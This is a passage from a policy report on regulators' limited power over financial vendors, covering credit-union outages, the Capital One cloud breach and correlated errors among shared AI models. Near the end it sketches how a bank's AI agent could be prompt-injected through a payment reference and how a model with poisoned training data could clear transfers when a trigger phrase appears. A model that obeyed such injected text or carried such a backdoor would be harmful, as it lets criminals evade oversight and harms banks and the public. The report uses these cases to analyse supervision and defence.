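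The two gaps make each other worse. Suppose a credit union's core provider offers a loan-underwriting tool built on a frontier model, and the developer's new version of the model treats irregular income more harshly. NCUA has no power to question the core provider or the developer about the change. It can ask whether the credit union tested the new version, but it has given credit unions little guidance on how to do so. The credit union might notice only that it was approving fewer self-employed applicants.

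Restoring the 1998 power would let NCUA question the core provider, but it might not let NCUA question the developer. The agency wanted authority similar to the banking agencies', so it would probably face the same dispute over whether that authority extends to developers.

### Ransomware at Ongoing Operations

Ongoing Operations hosted computer systems for credit unions and helped them prepare for disasters. It suffered a ransomware attack on 26 November 2023, and about 60 credit unions had outages.

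The outage affected Mountain Valley Federal Credit Union in Peru, New York, which had $52.5 million in assets. Its data processor, FedComp, relied on Ongoing Operations' parent company for hosting, so the company that failed appears to have been a fourth party to the credit union. CU Times (2023) reported that FedComp told Mountain Valley at 11 p.m. on 9 December that online banking was working again. On 14 December the credit union was still posting debit card transactions from the outage, and its November statements were going to be late.

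Before the attack, FedComp could have asked for audit rights and evidence of working backups in its contract with its host, Ongoing Operations. Mountain Valley could have asked FedComp how it checked its own suppliers, and NCUA could have asked Mountain Valley whether it had done so. NCUA could not inspect the backups itself. If credit unions owned part of Ongoing Operations, NCUA might have had contractual access to its books, subject to the weaknesses already described. The banking agencies could have examined the company's work for any banks it served. But NCUA had warned the year before that the banking agencies had no authority over vendors that served only credit unions, and that for those vendors, nobody had to notify either the banking agencies or NCUA.

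NCUA's 72-hour rule, which took effect on 1 September 2023, less than three months before the attack, partly closed the notification gap. It required the affected credit unions to report but placed no duty on Ongoing Operations. The banking agencies' 2021 rule does place a duty on banks' vendors, but only to notify their bank customers. A bank then has 36 hours to tell its regulator after it determines that a serious incident has occurred. Bank examiners therefore also learn of many incidents from the banks. The more important difference is that bank examiners, unlike NCUA, can then ask the vendor what happened.

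During the two weeks of disruption, NCUA could talk to credit unions, work with other authorities and reassure members that their deposits were insured, but it had no power to require a recovery plan from the company whose systems had failed.

### Brokers, mortgage companies and their suppliers

Derivatives brokers, a larger and richer group of customers, had run into the same problem ten months earlier. On 31 January 2023 ransomware disabled software that ION Cleared Derivatives supplied to brokers for processing futures and options trades. The attack affected 42 of ION's clients, and some brokers went back to processing trades by hand. The CFTC did not supervise ION, but it depends on brokers for daily data on large traders' positions. Without accurate data, for about three weeks it had to hold back its weekly report on who holds what in the futures markets.

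The CFTC could require the brokers to keep records and eventually supply the missing data, but it had no routine power to examine ION. It could probably have subpoenaed the company while investigating a breach of the law, though that would have come too late to find a weak backup system. Since 2021, the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, had required its member firms to have a written framework for supervising outside providers, but this duty also fell on the firms and not on their vendors.

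Banking regulators might have had authority over ION, because the Bank Service Company Act extends to some affiliates of banks and several of ION's broker customers belong to banking groups. A federal agency's power to question a vendor can therefore depend on who the vendor's customers are. A frontier developer has customers in nearly every regulated industry, so one regulator might be able to examine part of its work while others with similar concerns could not.

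ION's clients did have one kind of leverage, since they could refuse to reconnect until they were satisfied that the software was safe. Refusing would protect a broker from the infection, but it would not restore the service sooner, and a broker without a ready substitute would prolong its own disruption.

In December 2023, after an incident that started entirely at a vendor, the CFTC proposed a rule that would make brokers and derivatives dealers manage the risks of relying on vendors and monitor the critical ones more closely. Even then, the proposed duties were for firms the agency already supervised.

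The FHFA has a similar gap. It supervises the Federal Home Loan Banks and the two giant companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2025, FSOC asked Congress to ensure that the agency had adequate examination and enforcement powers over services that third parties provide to these institutions. The FHFA should be better placed than NCUA to influence vendors through the institutions it supervises, since a mortgage software company would not want to lose Fannie Mae as a customer. But FSOC still wants the agency to have direct powers, which suggests it does not think the size of the customer is enough.

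### Two vendor failures after NCUA dropped its request

In the summer of 2026 a cyber incident caused a long outage at TruStage, which provides insurance and retirement products to credit unions and their members. TruStage says it serves 93 per cent of credit unions. By 12 August it faced 14 lawsuits and its status page still read "Investigating", according to *CU vendor TruStage faces 14 suits over monthslong outage* (Pape, 2026).

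TruStage told its customers that NCUA was aware of the event. A credit union that needed to report it could phone or email the agency, give its name and mention TruStage, and a voicemail was enough. This was sensible, because hundreds of credit unions would have learned little from writing separate accounts of the same incident. It also shows that the reporting rule may produce little information when a vendor is at fault. Only TruStage and the outside firms helping it investigate could find out what had gone wrong. State insurance regulators had some authority over TruStage because it is an insurer, but a technology vendor would not normally have such a regulator.

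One credit union brought a class action in July. Pape (2026), in *Credit union sues TruStage over cybersecurity incident*, described it as an early test of whether credit unions can hold vendors liable for the security they promise. Successful suits could compensate customers for their losses and give vendors a reason to take more care. But a case can take years, and a settlement may not tell other customers what caused the incident.

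In September an overheated data centre knocked 23 credit unions offline. Only nine months earlier, NCUA had told FSOC that it might no longer need the power to examine such vendors (Pape, 2026).

### The case against vendor authority

America's Credit Unions says in *GAO report finds NCUA lacks tools to aid AI oversight* that it opposes giving NCUA authority over vendors. Credit union trade groups have long argued that new examinations would duplicate checks by credit unions and other regulators. They also object to the cost, which would fall on credit unions because they fund the agency, and say that NCUA could get what it needs with its existing tools.

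Kyle Hauptman, NCUA's chairman in 2025, raised a different worry in his reply to GAO, that more power over vendors might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions and create financial and operational risks for them. Presumably, a technology company with a few small credit unions among its customers might drop them rather than accept federal examination. In remarks to FSOC in December 2025, he instead stressed cooperation and information sharing between agencies (NCUA, 2025).

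The duplication argument is fairly strong for a company like Fiserv, which the banking agencies already examine every year, but weak for a vendor that serves only credit unions. On cost, NCUA said in 2022 that it would need more specialist examiners but expected no dramatic increase, partly because it could share the banking agencies' work. It gave no dollar estimate, so credit unions had some reason to be wary. Evidence against the claim about existing tools includes the vendors that turned NCUA away before 2013 and the banking agencies' decision to exclude it in 2016.

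Hauptman's concern that some vendors would leave is harder to assess. GAO answered that the authority would help NCUA monitor vendors and protect credit unions, which does not address it. Banks still have plenty of vendors despite the Bank Service Company Act, but credit unions are often smaller customers. Records of which vendors raised prices or withdrew from 1998 to 2001, when NCUA had the authority, might offer some evidence, if anyone has them.

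Supporters' main argument is that many credit unions share the same vendors. American Banker's *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot. Congress must act to eliminate it* cites one core processor's advertised claim that its clients held 90 per cent of the credit union system's assets. An attack on such a company could cut off tens of millions of people from their money at once. This is a good reason for someone to examine the company, but the banking agencies may already be doing so if it also serves banks.

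### Whether vendor authority improves outcomes

There is very little evidence for settling the argument by comparing NCUA with the banking agencies. The FDIC's inspector general found that the banking agencies have not measured the results of their vendor examinations. There seems to be no study of whether vendors that federal examiners visit have fewer outages, or recover faster, than similar vendors they do not visit. NCUA's count of 588 incidents cannot fill the gap, because NCUA and the banking agencies use different reporting rules and supervise institutions of very different sizes. Credit unions may also benefit from bank examinations of the vendors they share with banks, in which case a simple comparison would understate what the examinations achieve.

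NCUA's list of past losses is limited evidence that examining vendors would have prevented them. The most expensive example is a credit union whose failure cost the deposit insurance fund $170 million. Its managers had hidden fictitious loans, and weaknesses in the vendor's data system slowed the discovery of the fraud. But NCUA already had full authority over the credit union and did not stop the fraud in time. The vendor had only 35 credit union clients, so a programme that examined the riskiest vendors first might not have reached it. NCUA also calculated that at least 73 credit unions had incurred losses connected with CUSOs between 2007 and 2020, but nobody knows how many of those losses an examination would have prevented.

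The voluntary reviews are better evidence, because NCUA found specific security weaknesses and the vendors declined to fix them. The banking agencies got First Data and Jack Henry to sign agreements, so authority over vendors probably makes it harder for a company to refuse an inspection or ignore the findings. That authority is likely to help most with familiar problems, such as backup systems or cooling in a data centre, which examiners know how to check. NCUA would be much less prepared to examine a vendor's use of a frontier model, because its own guidance on models still covered only interest rate risk when GAO reviewed it.

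## The Capital One breach of 2019: who was held responsible

Unlike NCUA, the federal banking agencies can examine a bank's vendors. A theft of data from Capital One in 2019 gave them a reason to examine its supplier Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, which rents computers and storage to millions of customers. The regulators penalised Capital One, which had already paid the CFPB's penalty over its call centre in 2012. They took no public action against Amazon, although two senators argued that Amazon's design had contributed to the theft.

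### What happened

On 22 and 23 March 2019, an intruder got into Capital One's systems on Amazon's cloud through a security control the bank had misconfigured. The intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of it came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, and included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. Capital One also found that the copied data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian social insurance numbers. According to the bank, the government believes it recovered the data and has no evidence that the intruder shared it or used it for fraud.

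Capital One's own monitoring missed the theft, and the bank learned of the weakness on 17 July, almost four months later, when an outside researcher reported it. The intruder, a former Amazon employee, had posted about the theft online and another user had noticed, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, which means the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the service. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, including their data, applications, firewall settings and user permissions. How much the customer handles depends on the product. A customer that rents a basic virtual machine must do all the security configuration, whereas with a ready-made storage service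 Amazon also runs the operating system and the customer mainly manages data and permissions.

This division is sensible for most jobs. Amazon cannot know which of Capital One's employees should be able to read credit card applications, and Capital One cannot guard Amazon's buildings. The division is less helpful for a setting that Amazon designs and the customer operates. If Amazon supplies a machine with a protection switched off, the customer is responsible for switching it on, but Amazon chose the default. The division is also Amazon's own account of who is responsible, and a bank remains answerable to its supervisor however Amazon divides responsibility.

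### The dispute over the cause

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) traces Capital One's problems to about 2015, when the bank failed to assess the risks properly before moving its technology to the cloud. The OCC also found badly designed network controls, inadequate protection against data loss and poor handling of security alerts. Capital One's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not report effectively on the ones they identified. When they raised certain concerns, the board failed to hold managers to account. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC made no finding about whether Amazon's design was adequate.

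In October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon. Their letter, quoted in *Wyden and Warren to FTC* from Wyden's office, argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness in its service that the thief used, and that its competitors had dealt with the same weakness years earlier. In the senators' view, failing to fix it might be an unfair business practice under federal law.

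The senators had an email from August 2018 in which a security expert warned Amazon about the problem and recommended protections that Google and Microsoft already used. Amazon replied that it would consider the suggestion. American Banker reported that the senators' letter also pointed to five years of public discussion among experts, including talks at major conferences. *State of Cloud Security*, a study by Datadog, which sells security monitoring, likewise found that Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforced a similar protection by default, while Amazon's customers had to turn theirs on.

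Amazon blamed the bank. Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, had written to Wyden in August that the attack began with a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured, and that the bank's permissions, "likely broader than intended", made it worse. CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no 'significant issues' at other companies* describes the letter, in which Schmidt said that the weakness the senators focused on was only one of several ways to reach the data once past the firewall. An AWS spokesperson later called the senators' claim "baseless". The FTC said only that it had received the senators' letter, and no public case against Amazon appears to have followed.

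Both accounts can be true. Capital One could have prevented the theft by configuring its firewall properly, and a safer default at Amazon might have stopped or slowed the thief after the bank's mistake. How much the default mattered depends on whether there were other routes to the data, as Schmidt claimed. No regulator has publicly tested that claim. Amazon had an obvious interest in making it, but it is plausible if the permissions were as broad as he described. The senators had stronger evidence about what Amazon knew than about whether fixing the weakness would have protected the data.

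### What Amazon changed

In August 2019 Amazon began scanning for signs that customers had made similar mistakes, so that it could warn them. On 19 November, the month after the senators' letter, it added a layer of protection to the part of the service in dispute. According to AWS's *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019), customers could require the new protection on new and existing machines but did not have to.

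The announcement does not mention Capital One, and Amazon has maintained that the older version is also secure. Amazon had presumably started work on the change before the senators wrote, so it is hard to tell whether the breach, the 2018 warning or political pressure prompted it. There is no public sign that a regulator ordered the change.

Customers were slow to adopt the safer version. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) examined more than 600 of the company's own clients and found that 93 per cent of their Amazon virtual machines still did not require it. Datadog attributed this to "a lack of secure defaults".

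Amazon then changed the defaults in stages. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), the safer version became the default in Amazon's new operating system in March 2023 and in its quickest way of launching a machine that November. Amazon planned to make it the default on newly released types of machine from mid-2024, more than four years after introducing it. Amazon probably waited partly because the change would have stopped some customers' older software from working.

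*Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that half of machines enforced the safer version by 2025, with lower rates among older machines. The samples differ between years, so the comparison is rough, but the timing fits Datadog's explanation. If that explanation is right, Amazon's change of default raised enforcement more in two years than leaving the choice to customers had in three.

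### Who paid

In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) called this the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach. The money went to the Treasury. OCC (2020) gave the bank some credit for notifying customers and for its efforts to put things right.

The OCC also ordered the bank to improve its controls, and the Federal Reserve (2020) issued a parallel order against its parent company. The board had to set up a compliance committee with at least three members who were not officers of the bank, and the bank had to write plans documenting the risks of its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Capital One to Pay $80 Million Penalty Over Hack in OCC Accord* (2020). The OCC lifted its order in 2022, saying the bank no longer needed the extra oversight, Banking Dive reported.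 The Federal Reserve (2023) ended its order the following July.

Customers filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon, which the courts combined into one case. In September 2020 the judge rejected most of the companies' arguments for dismissing it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) noted that the claims against Amazon went ahead even though Amazon's relationship with the bank's customers was indirect. Amazon then asked the judge to decide the claims in its favour without a trial.

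The parties settled in December 2021, before the judge had ruled on that request (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2022). Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to a class of about 98 million Americans, or a little under $2 each before lawyers' fees. Edwards (2021) reported that the deal also released Amazon from the negligence claims. Both companies denied liability, according to American Banker, and no court decided whether Amazon's design had been negligent.

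Regulators do not appear to have required anything of Amazon. In its order against the bank, the OCC reserved the right to pursue "institution-affiliated parties", a category that can include outside contractors. This is probably standard wording, and there is no public sign that the OCC used this right against Amazon. Any recommendations that examiners gave Amazon would be confidential.

### The Federal Reserve's visit

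Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in April 2019, a few weeks after the theft and three months before Capital One discovered it. This was the first formal examination of a cloud company, according to Central Banking's *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*.

The examiners concentrated on Amazon's resilience and backup systems. They could read documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. When officials later requested more documents, Amazon asked how the regulator would store and use them, who would see them and for how long, according to Banking Dive. Some of this caution was reasonable for a company that holds other companies' data, but it also suggests that a supplier of Amazon's size can treat an examination as a negotiation. The customers' lawyers, who could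 use a court's power to compel evidence, did much better. They reviewed more than 350,000 documents from the two companies, but by then the data had been stolen a year or more earlier.

The same examiners supervised Capital One, and they did not seem to know about the theft, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. They can hardly be blamed for that, since the bank did not know either. But a review of backup systems was unlikely to uncover this kind of weakness, because backups help a service recover after a failure and do not stop a thief from reading the data. To find the weakness the senators described, an examiner would have had to ask how Amazon's default settings compared with its competitors', and none of the published accounts mentions an examiner asking this.

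The visit did not immediately lead to a regular programme. In November 2019 the Federal Reserve was still considering whether to begin examining companies that store banks' data, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*. The Fed later hired more staff to examine cloud companies, and Britain has since designated Amazon's cloud arm for direct oversight.

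### What a penalty on the customer changes

The fine and the orders gave Capital One strong reasons to fix its own firewall, permissions and audits, but much less reason to press Amazon for a safer default. The bank could protect itself more cheaply by changing its own settings, and most of the benefit of a new default would have gone to Amazon's other customers.

A penalty on a customer can still change a supplier's design, but only if customers know the design is weak and have enough influence to get it changed. Experts had discussed this weakness in public for years, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Capital One probably had its best chance to bargain around 2015, before it moved its systems to the cloud. The OCC says the bank failed to assess the risks at that time. A better assessment might have led it to ask Amazon for the protection that Amazon's competitors offered.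 Once the bank's systems were on Amazon's cloud, leaving would have been expensive, and Amazon had millions of other customers.

There is a good case for penalising the bank anyway, because it chose the permissions and knew how sensitive the data was. Excusing it would have rewarded inattention. However, penalising one bank does not change the default for everyone else.

The same issue now arises with AI services. By default, Microsoft's Azure cloud sets up its AI service with long-lived access keys, which are passwords used by software. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97 per cent of organisations using Azure left this default unchanged. A bank could switch the keys off, and its supervisor could reasonably expect it to.

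A bank could deal with some faults in a frontier model in much the same way. Suppose the model inside FIS's anti-money-laundering agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in the text it reads, and the developer offers a filter against this but leaves it off by default. A criminal writes in a payment reference that investigators have already cleared the transfer, and the agent gives the case a low priority. The bank could ask FIS to turn on the filter, and could have its own staff check a sample of low-priority cases. If a regulator fined one bank for neglecting these precautions, others would probably adopt them. But the filter would stay off for customers in other industries until the developer changed the default.

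Suppose instead that someone tampers with the model's training data, so that the model treats any transfer as harmless when a rare phrase appears in the payment record. The bank's tests do not include the phrase, so the model passes. The bank cannot remove the fault by changing a setting, because the fault is in the model's weights, which the bank does not control. Staff might catch a few of the transfers by chance but would have little reason to suspect the model.

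A fine would probably lead the bank to buy more of the same tests that had already missed the fault. Capital One could at least have compared Amazon's defaults with those of other cloud providers and read the public warnings. With a tampered model, the bank would have no warning to read, and even the largest bank cannot demand that a developer fix a fault nobody has told the bank about. The developer would have to find the tampering and retrain the model, and a regulator with power only over the bank could not order the developer to do that.

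## Concentration: risk that no single bank's examiner can see

A tampered model would probably be running at many banks at once, but a bank examiner looks at one bank at a time. The examiner can ask whether the bank chose its model carefully, tested it and planned for losing it. A bank can satisfy its examiner on every point and still add to the number of banks that would be in trouble on the same day, which the examiner cannot work out from one bank's answers.

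### Twenty banks and one model

Suppose twenty banks each use an AI model to check payments, and each faces a 2 per cent chance every year of a serious fault in its model. If the banks use twenty unrelated models, a fault at one bank doesn't make a fault at another more likely, and the chance that ten or more banks have a fault in the same year is about 1.6 in a trillion. If all twenty use one model and share its faults, the chance is 2 per cent.

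The expected number of failures is 0.4 a year in both cases (20 × 0.02), and each bank's own risk is the same. An examiner who read one bank's file would find the same test results and risk rating either way.

The record of all twenty banks could mislead a regulator, because sharing a model is more dangerous but will usually produce a cleaner record. At least one bank has a fault in about one year out of three when the models are unrelated, but in only one year out of 50 when the banks share a model.

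Adding a second model helps less than one might expect. If ten banks use one model and ten use another, and the models fail independently, the chance that all twenty banks fail in the same year drops to 1 in 2,500. But the chance that at least ten fail rises to almost 4 per cent, because either model could bring down ten banks. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many simultaneous failures the payment system can withstand.

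### What regulators have counted

To measure concentration, regulators have to know which banks depend on which companies. Early work concerned cloud companies. In a February 2023 report on the financial sector's use of the cloud, the US Treasury concluded that concentration "likely exists across banking, securities, and insurance markets", according to The CyberWire's *US Treasury Department warns of cloud risks*. However, the Treasury and the regulators still had significant gaps in their data and could not properly assess how an incident at a large cloud company would affect the sector.

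The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) contains some of the most detailed public figures on AI. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets, surveyed 118 firms, including 50 British banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Outside companies had supplied a third of their AI applications, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Foundation models, the large pre-trained models that include frontier models, accounted for 17 per cent of applications.

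The survey asked each firm to list its top three outside suppliers of models, of cloud services and of data. The three model suppliers named most often accounted for 44 per cent of mentions in that category, compared with 18 per cent for the top three in 2022. The top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73 per cent of cloud mentions, somewhat less than in 2022.

The 44 per cent is a share of mentions and does not measure how much firms use the models. A bank whose lawyers summarise contracts with a model counts the same as a bank that depends on it to stop fraud. Firms rated only 12 per cent of their foundation-model applications as highly material to the business, so losing a model in 2024 would probably have been a nuisance for most firms. These figures are now two years old. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a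 fourth survey was due in 2026, and the AI Consortium, a forum the Bank and the FCA run with industry, was due to produce a report that year covering concentration among model suppliers.

Many other authorities appear to know less. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reported that fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Several judged concentration by which suppliers firms used most. There was little sign of in-depth work on substitutability, which for AI means how quickly and cheaply a bank could replace a model.

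The authorities generally surveyed financial firms but not the AI companies. Even the better attempts to identify critical applications tended to rely on each firm's own judgement. Those judgements are a weak basis for measuring concentration, because a tool that is fairly unimportant to each of a hundred banks may be very important to the banking system.

The European Union has begun to count actual failures through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The first annual summary, the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), covers 3,383 incidents in 2025 and attributes 29 per cent of them to failures at third parties. About a third of all the incidents affected more than one country.

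The 29 per cent figure needs some care because third parties here include other financial firms and payment infrastructure as well as technology companies, and even vendors with a single client. Each affected firm also files its own report, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of "incidents". The authorities do not say how many separate failures lay behind the total. Two-thirds of the incidents, they report, caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions, so the system could absorb most of these failures.

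### Three vendors built on the same model

Lists of suppliers can miss concentration. One bank might buy the FIS anti-money-laundering agent, a second a fraud detector from a start-up, and a third a program that sorts customer complaints. Each bank names a different vendor to its regulator. If all three products run on Claude, the banks share a supplier that none of them has listed. Mountain Valley Federal Credit Union was in a similar position in 2023, when ransomware at the company hosting its data processor cut off the credit union's online banking.

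*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of generative AI in American banks, measures vendor overlap on a scale from 0, when two banks share no AI suppliers, to 1, when they share all of them. For the three banks in this example, a regulator would calculate an overlap of 0 from their contracts but 1 from the underlying models.

Some dependence is even harder to spot. According to the Financial Stability Board, when firms modify a model they bought, some report it as a third party's and others as their own. A fourth bank that had adapted Claude might therefore report no AI supplier. The firms in the British survey seem aware of the problem. They expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the risks that would grow most over the following three years, and 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of third-party models.

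A regulator could uncover the shared model by collecting a few facts about every important application:

- the vendor, the developer, and the name and version of the model
- the cloud company that runs it
- the task the bank uses it for, and how long the bank could manage without it
- the replacement the bank would use, and whether it has tried it

The banks would have to use the same names for the same models, and someone would have to combine their answers. The EU already requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The Financial Stability Board suggests also measuring the share of a firm's ordinary purchased software that relies on underlying AI.

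Indirect supervision should be fairly good at finding out which models banks' vendors use. FIS has publicly announced which model its agent uses, so a bank that asks should get an answer. A regulator without authority over vendors could still require every bank to ask. Keeping the records current is harder, because a vendor can change models overnight or send different requests to different models.

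Even a perfect list of models would not show which of them make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. On the questions that both got wrong, about 22 per cent of the test, the models gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A regulator could use this method by giving the same invented payments to many banks' systems and comparing the mistakes. It would need the banks' cooperation but no access to the developers.

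### When the service stops

Concentration can do harm in two ways. Many banks may lose a service at the same time, or they may keep using one that gives them all the same wrong answer, which is harder to notice than an outage.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that its customers run on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and technicians had to repair them by hand.

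Some cautious CrowdStrike customers had set their software to stay a version or two behind, so that others would run into any bugs first. That setting did not apply to the type of update that failed. An examiner visiting a bank that used the setting a month before the failure could reasonably have praised the precaution. CrowdStrike later promised to release these updates in stages and give customers more control over them, changes that only the supplier could make.

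The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 started in northern Virginia, where a fault in an automated system left other programs unable to find the address of one of Amazon's main databases. Problems lasted for much of the day and affected the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions depended on the Virginia site, so a customer could be affected by a failure there even if it had spread its systems across Amazon data centres in other parts of the world and kept no data in Virginia.

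Authority over a supplier does not guarantee that the supplier's systems will keep working. The euro area's own central banks, together called the Eurosystem, run the main system for large euro payments. In February 2025 it was down for about ten hours, and some people received their salaries and pensions late. The European Supervisory Authorities blame a storage component that malfunctioned in a way nobody had seen before in similar systems.

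An outage at a frontier developer could affect banks in much the same way. Some investors already seem to rely on these models. In a 2024 working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

Supervisors have long asked banks to prepare for outages. A bank using the FIS agent could keep enough human investigators to handle urgent cases for a week, or have a second model ready. Each bank's examiner can check such a plan, but may not notice that forty other banks have chosen the same second model. Its developer might not have the computing power to serve them all at once. The developers of the two models might also rent from the same cloud company or depend on the same chips. The Board describes specialised chips as the most concentrated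 part of the AI supply chain.

### When every model makes the same mistake

A shared error can go unnoticed for months. If a model wrongly clears a certain type of shell company, every bank that uses it will report fewer suspicious cases and might take this as good news. A bank that compares its results with those of its peers will find nothing unusual.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled it formally in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a scoring rule may look like the best choice to each firm that adopts it, yet can leave society worse off than noisier but independent judgements would, because the firms now make the same mistakes.

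Banks could avoid this by using different models, provided that those models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this on more than 350 language models. They compared every pair among 71 models on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than other pairs, as did two accurate models, even from different companies.

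The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But the result suggests that if one bank's model misjudges a borrower, banks using quite different models might turn the borrower down too.

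More recently, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models closer to the present frontier. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two AI-written answers was better, using 400 pairs for which the right choice was known. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

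Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4. If the correlation were similar on a bank's own tasks, having one frontier model check another's work would protect the bank much less than it might think.

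Weaker models made more errors than frontier models, but different ones. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was still slightly more accurate than the vote of the mixed group (93.3 against 91.5 per cent).

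Other measurements vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Part of this correlation comes from the method, which subtracts the actual outcome from each forecast, so two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 within a group of other models. A regulator would be unwise to apply a correlation measured on one task to another, such as detecting money laundering.

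A more basic objection is that models may give the same wrong answers because the questions are hard, not because the models are alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

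However, the same paper shows that this correction can go too far. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, because the analysis had labelled the questions they all got wrong as "hard". The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which could answer some of those questions. If every available model shares a weakness, this method may treat the resulting errors as a sign that the question is difficult. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier models hardly changed on one dataset and fell a little on another. But they judged difficulty by the weaker models' results, which are an imperfect guide to which questions are hard for strong models.

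The reason the models agree matters less to a bank supervisor than to a researcher. If every model misses a shell company because the case is hard, the banks still miss it together. But the reason does affect what to do next, since a different kind of check might catch the case if the models share a weakness. If the case is hard for everyone, human investigators might well have missed it too, and AI would have added little to the risk.

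Agreement between models can also be useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models traded a single asset whose true value the researchers controlled. As the models took over more of the trading from traders who acted at random, prices followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. This time, prices strayed further from the true value as the models' share of trading grew, and when the models did all the trading, the average error reached five to seven times the baseline.

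This was a severe test because the models received unanimous commentary instructing them to trade on the lower figure, whereas real traders would see conflicting news. Each simulated market also contained only one family of models. In a separate part of the study, seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios, and the more capable ones behaved more alike. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to how similarly two models behaved.

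Models may copy one another less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic test of herding that had earlier been run on finance professionals. The models followed their own private information between 61 and 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. This is reassuring about panics in which everyone follows the crowd, but less so about a flaw that all the models had from the start, since they can make the same mistake without watching each other.

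### The case for sharing a large supplier

A bank may have good reasons for choosing the same supplier as other banks. A large supplier can afford better security staff and more backup equipment than a small one, and the Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced suppliers can improve a bank's resilience. It also warns that using too many suppliers may make a bank's systems too complex to manage well.

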